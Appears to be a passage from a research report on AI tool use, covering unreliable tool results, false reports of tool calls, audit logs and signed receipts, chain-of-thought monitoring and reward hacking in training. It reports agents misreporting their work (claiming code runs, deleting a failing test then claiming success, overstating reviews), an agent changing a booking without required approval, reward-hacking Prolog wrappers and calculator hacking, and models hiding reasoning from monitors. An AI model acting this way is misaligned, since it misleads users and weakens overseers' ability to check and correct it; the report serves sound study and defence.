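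Rejecting a bad result helps only if the model has a better source for the answer. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that ran each search twice and discarded both sets of results if their text differed too much. When half the results were corrupted, the filter blocked every corrupted one, but Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by only 3.6 points and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 3.3. The filter raised Qwen's success rate by about 21 percentage points on questions the model could usually answer from memory and lowered it by about 4 points on those it could not, though the drop could be due to chance. Simply warning models that tools may be unreliable raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

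Kaynar and colleagues instead used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a monitor. After an error, the monitor could suggest what the first model should try next. Before the final answer, ordinary code checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool result and recalculated simple totals. If a check failed, the first model could revise its answer once.

| Outcome | No remedy | Honesty instruction | Monitor |
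|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6% | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication, all faults | 17.3% | 13.7% | 10.8% |
| Fabrication, incomplete data | 38% | 40% | 32% |

The monitor was stronger than any of the models it supervised, so some of the gain may come from its advice rather than from checking. It helped least with incomplete results, where the problem was worst. These produce no error, and the monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. A total that matches the incomplete rows also passes the code tests. Comparing the number of rows received with the number in the database would catch the $32,000 mistake, but someone has to build that check for each tool.

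### What altered results can show

Real tools usually fail differently from a Python interpreter that multiplies its output by 1.2. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent slightly malformed requests to commercial data services. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level `vp` and none for `vice_president`, with no error in either case. When the request gave a company size as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service ignored the limit and returned 160,884 records.

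Models that received misleading empty results detected the problem in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they told the user that no matching records existed. When the researchers listed the permitted values in the tool's machine-readable description, failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Some of the researchers work for Monid, whose platform they used to reach the services. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) likewise found that missing data was the most common silent problem in a collection of scientific tools. The incomplete results in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues therefore resemble ordinary failures more closely than rescaled numbers do.

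When a code executor gives a wrong answer, the cause is usually the code the model wrote, as with the yearly formula for the loan. Altering the executor's output does not test whether the model would notice a mistake in its own code.

The override rate also covers only cases where the tool is wrong and the model is right, which are rare with a working calculator. A model that always trusted the calculator would do very well in practice despite scoring badly on this measure. An override rate of 33.5% for arithmetic is therefore not evidence that models should trust calculators less in general. Models have more reason to distrust search results, because false pages are common and attackers can plant them.

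Models made two errors with the altered results that a calculator's usual reliability does not excuse. They sometimes accepted impossible answers, such as a negative logarithm where the true value had to be positive, and they rarely told the user when their own reasoning had found a conflict. They could also have tested the tool with a simple calculation such as `1 + 1`. Within each problem, the harness multiplied every printed number by the same factor, so with a factor of 1.2 the result would have been 2.4. Running the original calculation again would have repeated the error.

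Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how often tools are wrong. The instruction to compare search results with prior knowledge lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points when the results were correct, and it lowered adoption of wrong results by 7.8 points. Even if every avoided error became a correct answer, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of searches returned wrong results.

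## Whether models report their tool use truthfully

Even when a tool works and the model reads its result correctly, the user usually sees only the model's reply. In that reply, the model can describe a call it never made, give a figure the tool never returned, or say that an unfinished task is done.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Suppose the user in the loan example does want to apply, and the assistant replies that it ran the calculation, that the calculation gave 13,488.50, and that it has submitted the application. Each claim needs different evidence:

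| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ran a tool | An entry in the harness's log with the tool's name, the arguments and the time | Whether the call succeeded |
| The tool returned 13,488.50 | The raw output stored with that entry | Whether the value is correct |
| The application is in | The lender's own records, showing one application with the right details | Whether the assistant followed the rules on the way |

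Evidence for one claim about a tool call does not establish other claims about it. For example, a submission tool can return "received" while the lender's database still holds no application, so that response doesn't prove that the application was recorded.

### A model that claimed to use a laptop

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Its researchers and automated investigators held more than 1,000 conversations with the model. The model had no code tool, but it repeatedly claimed to have run Python code. When a user pointed out that a number it had offered as a prime was divisible by 3, it attributed the error to a copying mistake. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on a laptop.

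Transluce was looking for such claims, so these numbers do not measure how common the claims were in ordinary use. OpenAI says the released version of o3, which it no longer offers, did have Python and web browsing.

Transluce proposed several explanations. All language models sometimes invent facts, and training that rewards only correct answers may encourage bluffing. A model trained with a code tool may keep describing one when it has none. OpenAI's software also discarded the model's reasoning after each turn, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model had no record of its reasoning and could only say so or make up a plausible story. Transluce could not test these explanations against each other because it lacked the necessary access to training.

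### False reports in real coding sessions

Transluce returned to the subject in August 2026 with a study of ordinary use, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026). It covers about 8,600 sessions between developers and coding agents. Some came from Transluce's staff and the rest from SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset that pairs each session's messages and tool calls with the resulting code changes.

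The researchers looked for two behaviours. One was weakening the checks on the agent's work without permission. The other was "overselling", which means leading the user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. They built the measurement in four steps:

1. Claude Fable turned a short description of each behaviour into detailed grading instructions, which the researchers revised by hand.
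2. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases that the grader had marked as severe, and rewrote the instructions where it had gone wrong.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol argued the case against each severe verdict and then decided whether to overturn it. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the instructions again.
4. Claude Opus 5 graded the sessions, comparing what the agent told the user with its tool results and reasoning.

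A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. In one session, an agent converting a set of software tests to a new format deleted a test that it could not get to work, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted ✅".

Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. Transluce's headline figure of "around 2%" therefore describes SWE-chat, the public dataset, and the rate for both sets together is about 1%. The two sets differ in users and tasks, so neither rate is likely to hold everywhere. These figures exclude milder overselling.

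Agents give misleading reports far more often on tasks where they are likely to skip work. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review every file in a collection and compared their reports with the files they had opened. The agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a full review or did not mention the gap, so about 55% of all runs produced a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything. Agents required to use sub-agents covered more files, but most of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

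False reports also take time to resolve after they are discovered. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) examined SWE-chat sessions in which the agent itself later admitted a false or unsupported claim. Overstated success was the most common kind. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes. The sample excludes sessions in which nobody noticed the false claim, and those claims may have done more damage.

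### Runs that look finished

A developer can test the code that an agent writes, but a customer often never sees the record that a customer-service agent changes. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent confirms the request but leaves the special-requests field in the booking empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

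ThinkingBox is a simulated workplace for testing agents. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used it to run 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and insurance, 20 times per model. Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed. The researchers then worked out how many of the failures would have got past an evaluator who could see the conversation and tool calls but not the database:

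| What the evaluator checks | Failed runs that pass |
|---|---|
| The final reply signals completion and asks no question | 84.86% |
| The agent also made a call that changes records | 80.88% |
| The last tool result also contains no explicit error | 67.24% |

The final database was wrong in 98.95% of the failed runs, so at least 66% of the failed runs passed all three checks but left wrong records. These 12 models failed about twice as often as the best current models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 67.16% of its attempts according to Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*.

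Some of these runs contain plainly false statements. In one, an employee named Daniel asked for permission to edit data in an internal application. The tool returned an error because Daniel already had read-only access. His access stayed the same, but the agent replied that it had updated it.

But 67.24% is not a rate of false reports. In another task, a traveller wanted to move from a suite to a cheaper room, which required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval and told the traveller that the change had been made. That was true, although the agent had broken the company's policy. An agent can also update the wrong record and report success without detecting the error.

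### Logs written by the harness

The simplest remedy is a log that the harness writes and the model cannot edit:

1. Before running a call, the harness records the tool, the arguments and the time.
2. Afterwards, it stores the complete output, including any error, before shortening it for the model.
3. When the model writes its final reply, a person or program looks for the log entry behind each claim about tool use.

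This would have exposed the pre-release o3 immediately, because its log would have contained no code runs. It would also have exposed the false report to Daniel, because the error was the last tool result before the reply.

The log has to be somewhere the model's tools cannot reach. Otherwise, a coding agent with command-line access could change it, deliberately or while tidying up files. A sub-agent needs its own log, or the record will contain only what the sub-agent reported. The log also has to be detailed enough. If it shows that all tests passed but not which tests ran, a reader cannot tell whether the agent deleted a test first.

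### Signed receipts

Someone still has to match the log to the model's prose. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that does this automatically. For the loan calculation, it would work as follows:

1. The harness runs the code and creates a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, fingerprints of the input and output, and key facts such as the balance of 13,488.50.
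2. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.
3. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier.
4. The model writes its reply and labels each claim as a tool result, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. It also names the receipt that supports the claim.
5. A checker looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the facts. If the model states 13,884.50, the mismatch shows. If the model names a receipt that does not exist, the call was invented.
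6. The user sees the reply with a trust level for each claim or paragraph.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 simulated replies with planted errors and 600 without. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found, 89.1% of wrong facts, 87.6% of wrong counts, 82.3% of inferences presented as tool results and 78.4% of invented sources. It raised false alarms on 4% of the correct replies and added about 12 milliseconds of delay. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is 87.2%.

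Looking up a receipt is exact, so the missed fabrications presumably come from the harder step of finding claims in ordinary prose. Real false reports may also be subtler than planted ones. A model could describe a test suite as "in good shape" after one test failed, and no recorded fact would directly contradict it. The labels also require the model's cooperation. Across models, 85% to 92% of replies included them, and a dishonest model could label a guess as a tool result.

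The design has two weaknesses. As printed, the signature does not cover the count of results or the extracted facts, so someone with access to the stored receipts could alter those without invalidating it. The harness could prevent this by signing them too. The signature also uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can verify a receipt can forge one. That works inside one company, but an outside customer would need a public-key signature, which anyone can check but only the key's owner can produce.

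### Attested hardware

A signature does not help if the company that holds the key is the one giving a false account. It could sign a receipt for a calculation that it never ran. *Attestation* moves some of the trust from the company to the maker of its processor:

1. The processor loads the harness and the tool into protected memory, which the machine's operator cannot read or change, and computes a fingerprint of the code.
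2. The harness runs the calculation there and writes its log.
3. The processor signs the fingerprints of the code and the log, together with a random number from the user, which prevents the company from reusing an old log. The signing key is built into the chip.
4. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the code's fingerprint with that of the published version.

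Hardware attestation takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof of execution, but the user has to trust the chip, and researchers have extracted secret keys from processors of this kind. Attestation also covers only what happens inside the protected memory. If the harness requests an interest rate from a lender's server, the signed log records the rate that came back, but the user can't tell from the log whether that rate was correct.

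### Inspecting the final state

None of these records proves that a task is complete. ThinkingBox tests completion directly. Each run starts from a database with known contents, and the task's designers specify in advance what it should contain at the end. When the agent finishes, a program compares the entire database with that specification, so it finds unwanted changes as well as missing ones. The order of the tool calls does not matter. A language model judges only requirements that have no database field, such as whether the agent warned a traveller that a quiet room was not guaranteed.

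Outside a test, nobody has written down what the final database should contain. A harness can still read back the field the agent was supposed to change and compare it with what the user approved. This would catch the empty special-requests field, but not a change to an unrelated booking that the harness doesn't check. Microsoft acknowledges that such checks are only as complete as their specifications.

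The final state can also be right when the report is false. If an assistant claims to have verified a customer's identity but skipped that step, and the customer happens to be genuine, the records will look correct. Only the log can show that the check never happened. The remedies therefore cover different false reports:

| False report | Harness log | Signed receipt | Attested hardware | Final state |
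|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a call | Yes | Yes | Only through the log it protects | Only if the call should have changed a record |
| The model misstates a result | Yes | Usually | Only through the log it protects | Rarely |
| Someone alters the record afterwards | No | Yes, unless they have the key | Yes | No |
| The company runs a different program from the one it names | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
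| The tool reports success but changes nothing | No | No | No | Yes |
| The model claims a check that it skipped | Yes | Yes | Only through the log it protects | No |

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to write a separate account of any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. This method needs no outside record and could reveal problems that no log would show, such as a deliberate misreading of the request. But a confession is still a report by the same model, so it needs to be checked against logs wherever possible.

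### Whether "lying" is the right word

People normally call a false statement a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and wants the listener to accept it. A log can establish that a model's statement is false, but not what the model believed or wanted. Neither of the two large studies of coding agents tries to determine intent. Tosato checks only whether the agent did the work it reported. Transluce told its grader that "the test is not whether the assistant lied on purpose", according to the instructions it reproduced on the forum LessWrong.

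The word doesn't fit the laptop claims well. The pre-release o3 gained little by claiming to own a computer. A person given the same task could have made that claim truthfully, and a model that learned from human writing might continue in that voice. The word fits the deleted test better, because the agent noted the deletion in its reasoning just before it reported success.

Even a flagrantly false report can be weak evidence of lying. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent asked a user 16 questions through a faulty tool, which returned an empty answer each time. The agent recorded a specific decision by the user for every question and saved these decisions in a file for other agents to follow. Transluce graded this as severe because the agent had no basis for the answers. But the agent also stated in its reasoning that the user had made those choices, and nothing in the transcript shows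 that it believed otherwise.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for lies more directly by comparing a model's answer to a factual question under neutral conditions with its answer when it has a reason to answer falsely. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Researchers could adapt this test to tool use by asking an agent, outside its final report, which files it had opened. If the agent correctly answers that it opened 12 of 20 files but its report claims a full review, it has at least contradicted itself.

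The right remedy depends on why the model misreports. If it has lost track of what it did, showing it the log before it writes its report should fix most of the errors. If it misreports because reporting success earns a better grade, it may only learn from the log which claims the grader can check.

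## What tool calls reveal about a model's reasoning

Anyone with access to a harness's log can see what code a model ran and what the code returned, but it is harder to work out why the system gave its answer. A system's *auditability* is how well a person or program can work this out from the log.

Code is a more reliable record than written reasoning because the code produced the tool's result, while a model can write a sensible explanation and reach its answer some other way. But in the loan calculation, the log doesn't show why the model chose monthly compounding. It may have taken this from the question, or it may use monthly compounding for every loan, in which case it will miscalculate loans that compound at other intervals.

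### Written steps and executed steps

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) measured how strongly a model's written steps determine its answer, using four tasks in which a fixed rule links the two. In one task, models graded chemistry answers by marking each item on a list as true or false and then giving a total score. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the score again. For example, if a model had awarded 5 points for two items worth 3 and 2, changing the second mark to false should have dropped the score to 3.

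The 12 open models often failed to update their answers when their steps were edited. On three of the tasks, the answer matched the model's own steps but did not follow the edited ones in an average of 18 to 24% of cases, compared with 7% on the fourth task. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap. When it predicted the output of short programs, its answer matched its own written trace in 74% of cases, but also followed the edited trace in only 16%. It probably did not need the trace because it could work out the output directly from the program.

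In most tests, the gap fell below 3 percentage points when the model passed its steps to a tool and the tool computed the answer. The setup partly guarantees this, since the tool always applies the rule and the model only has to copy the steps into the call. This is still useful, because a teacher who corrects one mark can rely on the score changing to match. But the call doesn't show whether the model had good reasons for the marks.

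A tool call can also run properly but have little to do with the answer. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied two models that answer questions about small objects in large images and can crop the image to look more closely. Only 57% of one model's correct answers and 43% of the other's came with a crop that contained any object the question was about. In the other cases, the models may have guessed from the answer options or used the full image, which they could also see. When the crop missed the object, someone reading the log would likely conclude, wrongly, that the model had looked closely at the evidence.

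The record of tool calls also doesn't show how a model gets from the tool's result to its final answer. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) kept the musical facts the same and varied how much reasoning the models had to do after reading a tool's report. It found that open models were right every time when the report stated the answer, but only about 35% of the time when they had to derive it, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reasons before it answers, still scored above 80% when the answer took three steps to derive.

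### Prolog as a wrapper

Developers can try to get more of the reasoning into the code. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, attempted this with a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters. In Prolog, a program states facts and rules, and an engine derives the answer from them. The researchers used reinforcement learning on 1,750 grade-school word problems and compared three reward schemes:

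- The *correctness* scheme mainly rewarded the right answer, with smaller rewards for Prolog syntax and the requested format.
- The *similarity* scheme also rewarded programs that resembled a reference solution.
- The *structure* scheme added a reward for facts, rules and calculations in the program, and a penalty for writing the final number directly into it.

Under the correctness scheme, the model learned to solve the problem in prose and use Prolog as a wrapper for the result. One problem was about Louise, who needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. She bakes half of the remainder today and a third of what is then left tomorrow. The model worked through all of this in words, reached 10, and submitted this program:

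```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

Prolog duly returned 10. The model earned the full reward for correctness, but the engine had done no reasoning. A program that solved the problem could look like this:

```
total_cakes(60).
solve(C) :-
    total_cakes(T),
    { A = T / 2, B = A / 2, C = B - B / 3 }.
```

If Louise needs 120 cakes, a reader can change one number and get the new answer, 20, but the wrapper would still return 10. Its log entry is misleading if a user thinks a symbolic engine confirmed the answer.

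Readable code also exposes smaller mistakes. In a program about a worker called Walter, the model wrote `working_days(Walter, 5)`. Prolog treats a capitalised word as a variable, so this line means that everybody works five days. The mistake did no harm in a problem with one worker, but with two it could mix up their hours.

### The cost of structure

Mellgren and colleagues counted a program as *structurally valid* if it contained at least one fact or rule besides `solve` and at least one calculation in braces. They tested four prompts on 375 problems. They write that validity rose from 49.60% to 94.67% for one prompt when the reward included structure, but their results table lists both figures under the correctness scheme. The 49.60% is for a single attempt at each problem, and the 94.67% is for up to 20 attempts, stopping at the first that returned a number, whether right or wrong. With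 the structure scheme, the same prompt scored 42.40% and 90.40%, so rewarding structure slightly lowered its validity.

The effect that the text describes does appear with two other prompts. These are the results with up to 20 attempts:

| What the prompt asked for | Accuracy, correctness scheme | Accuracy, structure scheme | Validity, correctness scheme | Validity, structure scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
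| A short program that states the answer | 85.3% | 82.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A set code layout with intermediate steps | 89.9% | 83.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% |
| The same layout, after reviewing the reasoning | 88.5% | 87.7% | 1.3% | 91.5% |
| Every number in the problem as a named fact | 66.9% | 62.4% | 94.7% | 90.4% |

Mellgren and colleagues call the wrapper a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. They also conclude that developers must trade accuracy against auditability, though the trade-off is weaker than this suggests. With the prompt that asked for a review, the structure scheme raised validity by 90 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, or three problems out of 375. With the plain layout prompt, accuracy fell by 6.1 points, and by 21.1 points when the model had only one attempt. The prompt that required named facts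 produced the least accurate programs under either scheme, so its low accuracy comes mostly from the prompt.

The term "reward hacking" fits the layout-prompt rows better than the short-prompt rows. The short prompt's template specified `X = final numeric answer`, so a model that wrote a wrapper was following instructions. The layout prompt called for intermediate steps in code. After training to imitate reference programs under that prompt, the same starting model wrote valid programs 66.1% of the time, compared with 1.6% after reinforcement learning with the correctness scheme. The model could therefore write structured programs, but the correctness scheme gave it little incentive to do so.

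Structural validity is also a rough measure of auditability. In one run, the model calculated how many of 36 pets were rabbits with `{X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)}`. This is easy to follow, but it counts as invalid because the program defines no other fact or rule. A program with an irrelevant fact and a trivial calculation would count as valid.

The problems were easy enough for a small model to solve in prose. A wrapper works only if the model can find the answer first, and few models could add up 30 years of daily interest in prose. Training on problems that need more computation would probably lead the model to do more of the work in the program, even if the reward were for correctness alone.

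Hou and colleagues tried a different reward for their image model. It combined the correctness of the answer with a score for each tool result:

R = λ_acc × r_acc + λ_tool × r_tool

Here r_acc measures whether the answer is right, r_tool is the average score of the tool results, and the two λs set their weights. A judge model scored each result by whether it gave useful evidence for answering the question. The judge did not see the model's code or chain of thought, so the model could not earn a better score by describing a useless crop persuasively. Relevant crops became much more common, and accuracy did not fall. A wrapper might still pass this test, since a correct final number looks like useful evidence.

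### Tool-induced myopia

A model can also use code in place of reasoning that a task needs. Suppose a user asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 up. A model could test n from 0 to 39, get a prime each time, and answer yes. The correct answer is no, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The interpreter made no mistake and the log shows exactly which numbers the model tested, but the model was wrong to treat 40 cases as a proof.

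Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this kind of substitution *tool-induced myopia*, and they include cases where the final answer happens to be right. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model had judged Python helpful but not sufficient. They used 1,000 of these to test seven models with and without a code interpreter, on four measures:

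- **Accuracy** is the share of final answers that were correct.
- **Miss rate** is the share of steps in a reference solution that were absent from the model's solution.
- **Win rate** is how often GPT-5, acting as a judge, found fewer errors in the solution written with Python than in the same model's solution without it.
- **Step score** is a rating of the individual steps by a smaller model trained for that purpose.

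The last three measures cover only problems with correct final answers. Arrows show the change from working without Python to working with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate with Python | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% | 73.6 → 67.9 |
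| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 47.6% | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, Python made the models' answers more accurate but their reasoning weaker. However, the judge preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions when it used Python, and narrowly preferred o4-mini's. These two models also account for most of the gain in accuracy. The other five gained only 1.3 percentage points on average, so the judge mostly found weaker reasoning in models whose accuracy Python barely improved.

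None of the three measures of reasoning is very reliable. GPT-5 judged every comparison, including those between its own solutions. The step scorer rated GPT-5 far below GPT-4.1-mini, which solved fewer than half as many problems. The miss rate penalises any valid route that differs from the reference, and a computer search will skip steps that a person would write by hand. Solutions with more tool calls generally scored worse, but harder problems probably need more calls, so the calls may not have caused the lower scores.

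The researchers also read the ten solutions from each model that their measures had flagged as most suspicious. They found myopia in 54.3% of these selected cases, so the figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary solutions. When weaker models used code output in place of a derivation, they often signalled it with phrases such as "systematic checks show", while GPT-5 made the same substitution without comment.

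Training reduced the problem somewhat. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used pairs of solutions with the same results to train GPT-4.1 to prefer the solution that derived them over the one that relied on code. Its miss rate with Python fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and the judge preferred its new solutions to its old ones 58.2% of the time. Accuracy barely changed, from 27.0% to 27.6%, and the step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3. A one-sentence instruction to treat code as a hint also improved the judge's verdict but lowered accuracy to 25.1%.

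Models can use code heavily without thinking less. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found that the models that reasoned best with an interpreter checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal more often than the others. Training models to do these things more often improved two of the three models tested.

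A computer search may be enough for someone who only needs a number. If a problem has finitely many cases and the code tries them all, the search is a proof. Myopia matters when the user needs a reason that covers cases the code did not try, or wants to learn how to solve the problem.

### Monitoring actions and reasoning

Overseers often want to know whether a model did something specific, such as cheat, rather than all the reasoning behind its answer. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor, usually another model, can detect such behavior from the information it is given. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes it from *faithfulness*, which is whether the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. A chain of thought that omits some of that reasoning can still reveal a plan to trick the user.

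Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, scored monitors with the formula

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of innocent runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of misbehaving runs and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags every run scores 0, and one that flags each run with 50% probability scores 0.25.

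One study compared a monitor given only tool calls, tool results and final answers with one given only the chain of thought. The second did much better, and a monitor given everything generally did best. In coding tasks that were impossible without cheating, for example, one agent considered tampering with the clock and noted in its chain of thought that this was arguably cheating. Another agent hacked the tests and told the user that it had made the fix, but its chain of thought showed no sign of the decision to cheat.

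This is good evidence that tool calls cannot replace written reasoning, but it understates how much tool calls reveal. Seven of the 13 evaluations involved no tools, so the monitor of "actions" received only a final answer. Several of these tested whether a hint or a user's opinion had influenced the model, which is hard to tell from the answer alone.

Written reasoning helps monitors less when misbehaviour takes no planning. In one group of tasks, tools failed or essential information was missing, and some agents pretended to have finished. Monitors did worse on these tasks than on the other misbehaviour tests, because an agent can falsely claim success without reasoning about it first. A log of failed calls would expose many of these claims.

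Overseers can also ask a model for more reasoning after it has answered. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes asking questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning the model wrote before replying than when they saw only the reply.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this source of information could be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. At the end of 2025, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably reduce monitorability, but more recent evidence is less reassuring.

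OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make models harder to monitor. The first is solving problems without a chain of thought, which improved as base models got better at predicting text and with some changes to network design. The second is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which OpenAI tests with instructions such as using only lowercase letters. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase this control. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

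draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also links better text prediction to stronger unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish how long a task its models can do without a chain of thought. That measurement is close to a test of Roger's hypothesis that models must write down any long plan. In September 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra model reasoned less in visible text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

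Developers may be able to slow this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This improved monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their chains of thought less useful, including one that had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor. The method needs no monitor during training, so it does not directly teach a model to fool one.

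### Whether tools bring reasoning into the open

Tools reduce how much a model has to write. When a short program replaces pages of written arithmetic, as with the 30-year loan, overseers lose no information because the program still specifies every step.

Overseers lose information about a model's reasoning if the model delegates a computation and also stops explaining why it chose the program. A model that can reason well without writing its reasoning down could go straight from the question to the code. The log would then contain a long, exact calculation but no explanation of why the model chose it. An overseer could check the calculation but would know little about what the model would do on a slightly different question.

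Some choices can go into code as well. Suppose an assistant has to pick the cheapest loan from a list of offers. It could run one of these lines:

```
min(offers, key=lambda o: o.total_cost)
max(offers, key=lambda o: o.commission)
```

A reader can see at once that the second line serves the lender's sales staff. If the assistant had read the offers and named one without running code, a reader could have learned this only from its chain of thought, and only if the model had written it there. Developers can therefore make a system easier to audit by requiring it to rank, filter and total in code wherever the criterion is simple enough.

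This works less well for judgements. If the user wants a loan that suits an irregular income, the model might give each offer a suitability score and have the code pick the highest. The code guarantees that the scores determine the choice, as in the chemistry grading. But it doesn't show why the model rated an offer 9 out of 10, just as `C = 10` doesn't show how the model arrived at 10 in the problem about Louise's cakes.

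## Behaviours learned when training rewards tool use

Many faults seen in tool-call logs, such as wrappers and pointless searches, begin in training. Rewarding a correct answer with an outcome reward reinforces every step the model took to reach it, including steps that contributed nothing.

### Four attempts at the loan calculation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), described earlier, scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward across attempts from that attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The score applies to every token the model wrote in that attempt. For example, a model might make four attempts at the five-year loan question, with the grader giving 1 for the correct balance of 13,488.50 and 0 for anything else.

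| What the model did | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the correct formula | 1 | +0.58 |
| Ran the correct formula, then made a web search and ignored the results | 1 | +0.58 |
| Guessed the balance correctly and claimed to have run code | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrote the correct formula, but the interpreter timed out, so it gave an estimate | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The ignored search and the false claim about running code get the same positive score as the formula. The only negative score goes to a model that did nothing wrong until its tool failed.

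Over thousands of tasks, some of these errors cancel out. If searches whose results the model ignores are equally common in right and wrong attempts, their average score is zero. If they are more common in right attempts, perhaps because the model also searches more when it works carefully, training makes them more frequent. A small penalty for each call would discourage these searches, but also second calls that check the first.

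The false claim is harder to remove because the reward doesn't depend on it. If the model's guesses are usually right, training reinforces both the guessing and the claim.

Reward hacking is a more serious problem because the shortcut earns the reward. The Prolog wrappers and the proofs that exploited a bug around Lean's kernel are examples from earlier in the tool-use process. Both happened in training or experiments, but the public has also encountered a similar habit.

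### Calculator hacking

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI found a new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. For the loan question, it might enter the formula into the browser, get 13,488.50, and say it had looked the figure up. The figure would be right, but a user might believe that a lender's website had confirmed it.

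OpenAI traced the habit to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Under group scoring, even a small bonus could cause this, because the reward for correctness cancels out when every attempt is right, and the score would then depend only on whether the model opened the browser. The same cancellation occurs with the bonus for early code in Lin and Xu's experiment.

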